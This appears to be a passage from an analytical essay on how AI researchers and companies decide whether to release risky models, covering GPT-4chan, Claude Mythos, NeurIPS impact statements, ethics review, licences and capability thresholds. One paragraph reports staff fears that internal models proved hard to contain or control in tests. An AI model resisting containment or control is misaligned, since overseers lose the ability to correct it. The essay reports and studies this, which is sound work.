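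The account from Urbina's team is unusually good evidence that experts can miss a danger in their own work. The team had no obvious reason to invent a failing that made it look naive, although a story of sudden realisation does make a warning more memorable. A question from someone outside the field was enough for the team to see the danger, without any new facts about its software. Similarly, the researchers in the study by Deng and colleagues noticed possible harms as soon as they had to fill in a form about them.

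But the cause doesn't seem to have been a belief in neutral tools. Urbina and his colleagues explained that they had spent decades using computers to improve health. They thought of their software as medicine, so they pictured patients when they considered its effects. A researcher who believes that tools are neutral at least accepts that people could use them for harm, which may be harder to imagine for someone who sees the work as purely benevolent.

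Their response also depended on how they distributed the software. It was a commercial product, so they already decided who could use it, and they said they would restrict access to any models they offered to the public in future. They also encouraged other researchers to keep control of their models by offering them through a service. A company gives up little by doing this, and it may even help the business, but an academic who has promised a journal open code would give up more.

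### The maker who was also the user

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber with a doctorate in machine learning, released GPT-4chan. He had further trained EleutherAI's GPT-J on several years of posts from a 4chan forum notorious for racism and abuse. He then used bots running the model to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum, and he put the model on the sharing site Hugging Face for anyone to download.

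Kilcher told The Verge that this was a prank and "light-hearted trolling". He said his bots were milder than the forum's human users, that he had limited how much they posted and kept their code private, and that his critics couldn't name anyone who had been harmed. He also pointed out that the model did well on a test of truthfulness. In Bandura's terms, he compared his conduct with something worse and played down the harm, though he may have been right that 30,000 more offensive posts made little difference on that forum. He could not shift responsibility to users, as a toolmaker might, because he had been the first to use the model.

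Hugging Face restricted access to Kilcher's model and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. The company had also been cautious in 2019, when it decided not to release the large version of a system it had built on GPT-2. Later in June 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two Stanford professors, published an open letter condemning the way Kilcher had deployed the model, and several hundred people signed it. Liang and Reich accepted that researchers can have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, but thought Kilcher had shown none.

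The letter came too late to affect the release. It may have influenced other researchers, but we know only who signed it and can't tell who behaved differently because of it. Hugging Face could act faster because it controlled the download page.

### Claude Mythos and the models kept inside

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what it described as a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first, much as coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a flaw. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, relying this time on safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

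Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, which supported part of Anthropic's warning. But it couldn't tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws, so that part of the warning remained uncertain. Anthropic sells AI models and benefits when people believe they are powerful, a point critics had also made about OpenAI in 2019.

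The two restrictions worked differently, however. OpenAI withheld weights that students could reproduce within months. Rivals would have needed about seven months to match Mythos at exploiting flaws, if Epoch AI's estimate is right and they kept to the earlier trend. Anthropic's partners had roughly two months before the general launch. Anthropic also kept the weights of Fable 5 on its own computers, so it could release the model and still change the safeguards afterwards.

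On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These employees clearly don't think that danger begins with the customer, since they were worried about the models before any customer had them.

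The report doesn't give the share of staff who felt this way, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. It also shows that individual conscience has limited effect, because employees can object or resign but their managers decide. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This last point is fair, since a company can use a model for its own work without releasing it.

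Other companies published weights the same autumn. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to downloadable Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

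A company with a weaker model has less to fear from misuse and less to lose by giving the model away. Caution and commercial interest therefore both predict that the company with the best model will restrict it and that a company with a weaker one will release it openly, so the two decisions don't show that Anthropic feels responsible and Amazon doesn't. Amazon also rents out computers on which customers can run downloaded models, much as Google hoped to in 2019, and is a large investor in Anthropic, so it can profit from both strategies without a settled view of who is to blame for misuse.

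### Comparing the cases

| Who decided | How they saw their role | Who influenced them | What they stood to gain | Control after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Responsible for effects on society | Worried staff, then groups with copies | Attention while raising money | None once the weights were public |
| Leahy | Curious hacker, then a cooperative researcher | Shlegeris | Attention | Kept the full-size copy private |
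| Redmon | Once thought research was always good, later felt responsible | His own view of how people used YOLO | Little; he gave up a promising career | None over earlier versions |
| Urbina and colleagues | Improving health | Conference organisers | Sales of the software | Could choose its users |
| Kilcher | Prankster | Hugging Face, after the release | An audience on YouTube | None over downloaded copies |
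| Anthropic, Mythos | Giving defenders time | Not clear from public reports | Customers and a reputation for powerful models | Could change or withdraw access |

None of these people gave "it's only a tool" as the main reason for a decision. In the GPT-2 dispute, that argument came mostly from researchers judging OpenAI's choice, with nothing of their own to release. This counts against the idea that the self-image directly drives famous releases, though the self-image could still affect which dangers a field discusses or how much criticism a cautious laboratory gets.

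Other people made the most difference when they spoke up before the release and the researcher respected them, as Zellers's worried colleagues and Shlegeris did. The hundreds of people who signed a protest after GPT-4chan's release could only punish the researcher. Commercial interest gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to advertise danger, but it gave Google a reason to help people copy GPT-2. Control over access seems to have mattered at least as much as anyone's beliefs, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can be cautious and still sell it. Leahy and Redmon couldn't do that, so they had to give something up to be cautious.

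These cases are also a very unusual sample. Journalists write about a model when somebody conspicuously withholds it or causes a scandal by releasing it, and they rarely hear about teams that quietly post or abandon a risky model.

This selection can make the self-image appear to affect release decisions when it doesn't. Suppose 500 teams that see themselves as neutral toolmakers and 500 that don't each build something risky, and 90% of both groups release it. Suppose also that the press covers teams that withheld their work and publicly explained why, and that these include ten of the other teams but only one toolmaker team. It also covers releases that caused a scandal, nine by toolmaker teams and two by the others. Among the famous cases, nine of ten toolmaker teams released their work, compared with two of twelve other teams.

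Interviewing teams before they decide would avoid this problem, but researchers would first have to find the teams that will publish nothing. They could select cases by technology instead of by news coverage, list every face-swapping or voice-cloning project that a group of laboratories began in a given year, and use grant records to trace the projects that released no model.

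## Whether conference rules, review boards, licences and company policies changed releases

Conference rules apply to every team that submits a paper, including teams that get no press coverage. If researchers release risky work because they haven't thought about its effects, asking them to consider those effects should change some releases. If they are following incentives, or believe that misuse is somebody else's problem, asking should mostly change what they write. Most evaluations of such rules have measured what researchers wrote. Fewer have looked at how they designed their projects, and very few at what they released.

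### What authors wrote when they had to

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to include an impact statement, which had to discuss the work's good and bad consequences for society and didn't count towards the page limit. The organisers asked reviewers to check that the statement was adequate, but said they wouldn't reject a paper because of it alone. They also let authors write that the question was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen", which is how researchers who see themselves as neutral toolmakers describe their work.

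Few authors used the exemption. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers and judged that 10% had opted out. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applied ones. Statements averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

The requirement changed what authors wrote. Birhane and colleagues found that only two of 100 highly cited papers from earlier years mentioned possible harm. Ashurst and colleagues found "negative" or a synonym in 80% of the 2020 statements, though they call their word count a crude measure. Authors still used positive words more often than negative ones.

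*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined 300 randomly chosen statements. Of these, 24% discussed bias or fairness, 19% privacy, and 6% effects on the media, mainly misinformation. Efficiency came up in 30%, often without an explanation of how it would help society. Only 24% indicated who should deal with the harm. Some of these named companies or policymakers, and in some the researchers took on part of the work themselves. One team wrote that its method was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone", a mild form of the inevitability argument.

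Many authors didn't take the broader impact statement very seriously. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% thought it played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the subject. The survey was small, and because it was spread through mailing lists and social media, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

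The statement also came late. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that researchers have finished a project by the time they submit it to a conference. A team that noticed a danger while writing its statement could no longer redesign the model, but it could still decide not to publish the weights. None of these studies checked whether any team withheld weights for this reason.

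### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. NeurIPS (2021) said it wanted to cover more aspects of responsible research and fit them better into the writing of a paper. Authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist included a question about whether they had discussed possible harm to society, but the discussion was optional.

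After NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements, most papers left them out. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 32.9% of them. A year earlier, 90% of papers had contained more than an opt-out. The fall suggests that many authors had written about harm only because they had to. It may overstate the change in their attitudes, because the discussion now counted towards the page limit, and authors could use the extra page NeurIPS allowed for results instead.

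The team then read 231 of the statements closely. In 11% of them, authors proposed a way to reduce harm, and in five (2.2%), they had put one into practice. One of those five measures was a faster algorithm meant to save energy, which doesn't address misuse.

Authors mentioned malicious users in 14% of the statements, and some suggested they could do little about such users. One video team wrote that people could use its approach "for a variety of purposes beyond our control". Others left the problem to practitioners or future research, or observed that everyone in their subfield shared it. These authors saw that people could misuse their work but placed the responsibility elsewhere. This fits better with the hypothesis that the self-image shifts blame than with the hypothesis that it hides danger.

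Later versions of the checklist include an item called "Safeguards", which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces. Authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The suggested safeguards are usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. Authors can also answer "N/A", meaning the paper poses no such risks. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, but answering N/A to this item meets the requirement.

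*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) answered N/A and explained that "none of that applies to our paper", which may well be right. *Loki* answered N/A because its team had not released anything yet, but under the guidelines that answer should mean there is no risk. It isn't clear how often risky papers answer N/A. Someone could find out by comparing the answers in all of one year's papers on face or voice generation with the models their authors later posted.

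### When reviewers could say no

Ethics review gave NeurIPS more power than the checklist did. Ordinary reviewers flag a paper, specialists comment on it, and the organisers can reject it or accept it on conditions. Prunkl and colleagues report that in the 2020 pilot, ethics advisers assessed 13 papers with strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data. That year's official instructions contradicted each other about whether a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds, so it is uncertain why the four were rejected.

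In 2021 NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which later met the conditions. The organisers wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive", so these numbers don't mean that the process failed, but authors who cared only about acceptance had little reason to worry about it.

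Flagged papers had a lower acceptance rate (16% against 25.6%), and authors withdrew them more often. The flag may have put some people off, but reviewers also sometimes flagged papers they simply didn't like, which would produce the same difference.

Whether a paper was flagged for ethics review depended heavily on who reviewed it. In an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.11 for these figures. Reviewers also missed papers on generating faces and voices, which the organisers later found by keyword search. A team submitting a paper on face-swapping could therefore have gone through the whole process without hearing from an ethics reviewer.

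Reviewers found it easier to act on problems with data than on possible misuse, because they can check whether a team asked for consent but can only guess how strangers will use its model. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 31 papers in the conference's datasets track had confirmed ethical issues, often concerning consent or privacy. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the four most serious cases. NAACL, a conference on language technology, accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021. According to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of the conditions concerned how the researchers had treated human subjects. NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers that year, 3.77% of submissions, and reviewers in the main track flagged 76 for possible harmful applications.

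The best evidence on what authors do after their paper is flagged comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes reviews even for rejected papers. Among flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, they found 446 that later appeared elsewhere and compared the versions by hand.

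| What authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In the study, procedures include release, consent, access and oversight. Of the 76 papers, 71 involved a change in procedures, so at most 16% of all the teams changed their release plans, and the true figure is probably much lower.

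Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a team that abandoned its project because of a flag. They also looked only at papers that had failed the first time, so they couldn't see changes authors made to get a paper accepted. On the other hand, authors often improve their methods between submissions, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes anyway.

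The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often conceded a point while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left the concession out of the next version. This looks more like bargaining than a change of mind. The team invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three agreed. One accepted several concerns as fair but thought the main criticism was about presentation, and described peer review as "an editorial process".

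### Making the money wait

Stanford University required a risk review at the start of projects funded by its main AI grant programme. Researchers who won grants had to describe the risks their work posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of professors from several disciplines discussed the plan with them, and the programme paid out only after the review was complete. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who describe the process in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, designed it to cover the long-range effects that ordinary ethics boards should not consider under federal rules.

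The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 26 researchers (58%) said the process had influenced the design of their project, though with so few answers the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 37% and 77%. All 26 were willing to go through the process again.

This figure is much higher than the 17% at ICLR, but the two aren't comparable. The Stanford researchers reported on themselves to colleagues at the same university, and "influenced" could mean a small adjustment, whereas Nishi's team compared documents. Still, the Stanford process probably did lead to more changes in design, because a plan is easier to change than a finished experiment. The survey did not track what the researchers eventually released.

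Asking researchers about risks early may achieve little if nobody helps them answer. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British funder that asked applicants for nanoscience grants to list the risks of their work. Most listed minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance. Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields. The Stanford panel gave every team that kind of help, so the discussion may have mattered as much as the funding.

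### Licences, gates and hosting sites

A behavioural-use licence lets anyone download a model but forbids certain uses, such as harassment. The developer has to enforce it, which means finding the person who broke the terms and being willing to sue. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. Not all of these adoptions were separate decisions. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, required anyone who shared a modified version to keep the same restrictions, so one company's choice applied to thousands of other people's models.

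Many developers who use a model don't pass on its licence restrictions. In 2025, James Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face to the GitHub projects that used them. In 35.5% of cases, the project dropped restrictive clauses and adopted a permissive licence, so the next user would no longer see the restrictions. Some of these developers may not have read the original terms, and dropping a clause doesn't mean that anyone misused the model.

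In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, and many came with signs that their makers intended them for sexual images. People had built them from Stable Diffusion and a newer model called Flux, whose licences forbid such abuse. The licences had little visible effect on these users, though they may still deter companies, which have lawyers to advise them and money to lose.

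Gated access lets developers refuse a download instead of forbidding a use. On Hugging Face, they can require users to share their contact details and accept conditions, and approve requests individually or automatically. Automatic approval excludes almost nobody. Individual approval is stricter, but one approved user can defeat it by sharing the model. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan.

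Pressure on hosting sites can have faster effects, as GitHub and Google's earlier restrictions on the deepfake project showed. In May 2025 Civitai, which hosted most of the variants in the Oxford study by Hawkins's team, banned models of real people, citing new laws and payment companies' demands. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. The ban changed where people could get the models, and perhaps how many casual users came across them, without removing them from the internet or requiring anyone on Civitai to change their mind about responsibility.

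### Leaving dangerous data out of biological models

Some AI models design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, and researchers usually publish them with few restrictions. In *Biology AI Models Are Scaling Rapidly* (2025), Epoch AI found that only 3% of about 375 biological models had any safeguards. Many of the others may not need them, because they do narrow tasks with little potential for harm. The count would be more informative if it covered only the models that biosecurity experts consider dangerous.

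In March 2024 more than 90 researchers who use AI to design proteins made voluntary commitments, including one to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. No outside body enforces these commitments, and the signers were probably already more careful than average. The DNA commitment does have a practical advantage, because the supplier can refuse an order and its screening may catch a danger that a well-meaning designer misses.

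Caution more clearly changed the release of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, developed the model with several partners and published the weights, code and training data in February 2025. The team had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. When it tested the finished model, it found that the model performed poorly on these viruses, as intended.

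Because Evo 2's weights were open, outsiders could test whether leaving out the data prevented misuse. Later in 2025, James Black and colleagues reported that further training restored some of the missing ability. The omission therefore made misuse harder but did not prevent it. It also made the model less useful to people who study viruses in order to treat or prevent disease. The Evo 2 team strongly favoured openness but still accepted responsibility for what it released.

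### Capability thresholds and Anthropic's dropped promise

Several leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that tie release to capability thresholds. A company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. The company usually runs the tests and interprets the results itself. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them, but a company can still rewrite its framework.

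These frameworks have affected how and when companies release models. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It launched the model anyway, with filters against requests for help with such weapons and better protection for the weights. That summer OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it and judged that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. OpenAI published gpt-oss's weights in August.

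In its original 2023 framework, Anthropic went further and promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

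This is a version of the inevitability argument in which the rival is more reckless, and it can be correct, as the earlier arithmetic showed. But it depends on predictions about competitors, and its conclusion suits the company making it. It also leaves out the possibility that a public pause would persuade governments or other companies to act.

Two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so it could evidently still hold back a model when it wanted to. But the promise mattered most for cases where safety required stopping and stopping would be very expensive, and Anthropic no longer commits in advance to what it would do in those cases.

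### Reflection, control and commercial secrecy

The table compares the measures by who enforces them and what kind of change researchers have found.

| Measure | Who enforces it | Main change found | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS impact statement | Reviewers, weakly | More discussion of harm | Talk |
| NeurIPS checklist | Organisers, who require an answer | Fewer discussions than in 2020 | Talk |
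| Conference ethics review | Organisers | Mostly new wording; some new methods | Mostly talk |
| Stanford's review | The funder | Over half of respondents reported an influence | Design |
| Behavioural-use licence | The developer, in court | Wide adoption, poor compliance | Terms of release |
| Ban by a hosting site | The site | Thousands of models moved | Place of release |
| Data left out of Evo 2 | The team itself | Poor performance on excluded viruses | Design and release |
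| Capability thresholds | The company itself | Delays and added safeguards | Release |

Measures that only asked for reflection mostly changed what people wrote. People who controlled money, data or access could change more, even when researchers' opinions stayed the same. The evidence for this pattern is very uneven, though. Researchers read thousands of impact statements because NeurIPS published them, whereas much of the evidence about company frameworks comes from the companies themselves. Institutions may also adopt strict measures when they are already worried, in which case they would have been more careful even without the measures.

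Comparing conferences could provide better evidence. A researcher could list the papers on face generation at NeurIPS in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and at a similar conference that didn't require statements in those years, and record which teams published their weights. If the share of teams publishing weights fell in 2020 only at NeurIPS and rose again in 2021, the statement requirement would be a likely cause. If it fell at both conferences, something else was probably responsible.

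Commercial secrecy is the most likely alternative explanation. OpenAI withheld the size and training details of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. This strict form of pre-publication review probably changed more releases than any NeurIPS checklist, but its purpose was to protect the company's lead.

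Looking at whom a restriction keeps out can sometimes separate safety motives from commercial ones. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but withheld the code. It had consulted biosecurity experts, but an executive also told *Nature* that the company had to protect the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. After more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, it published the code in November and offered the weights to academics for non-commercial use. A rule against commercial use keeps out rival drug companies, which are unlikely to build weapons. Requiring an academic affiliation may keep out some dangerous people, so safety could explain part of the arrangement. The Evo 2 team made its model available to everyone, including companies, and withheld only the ability it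 considered dangerous, which commercial interest doesn't explain.
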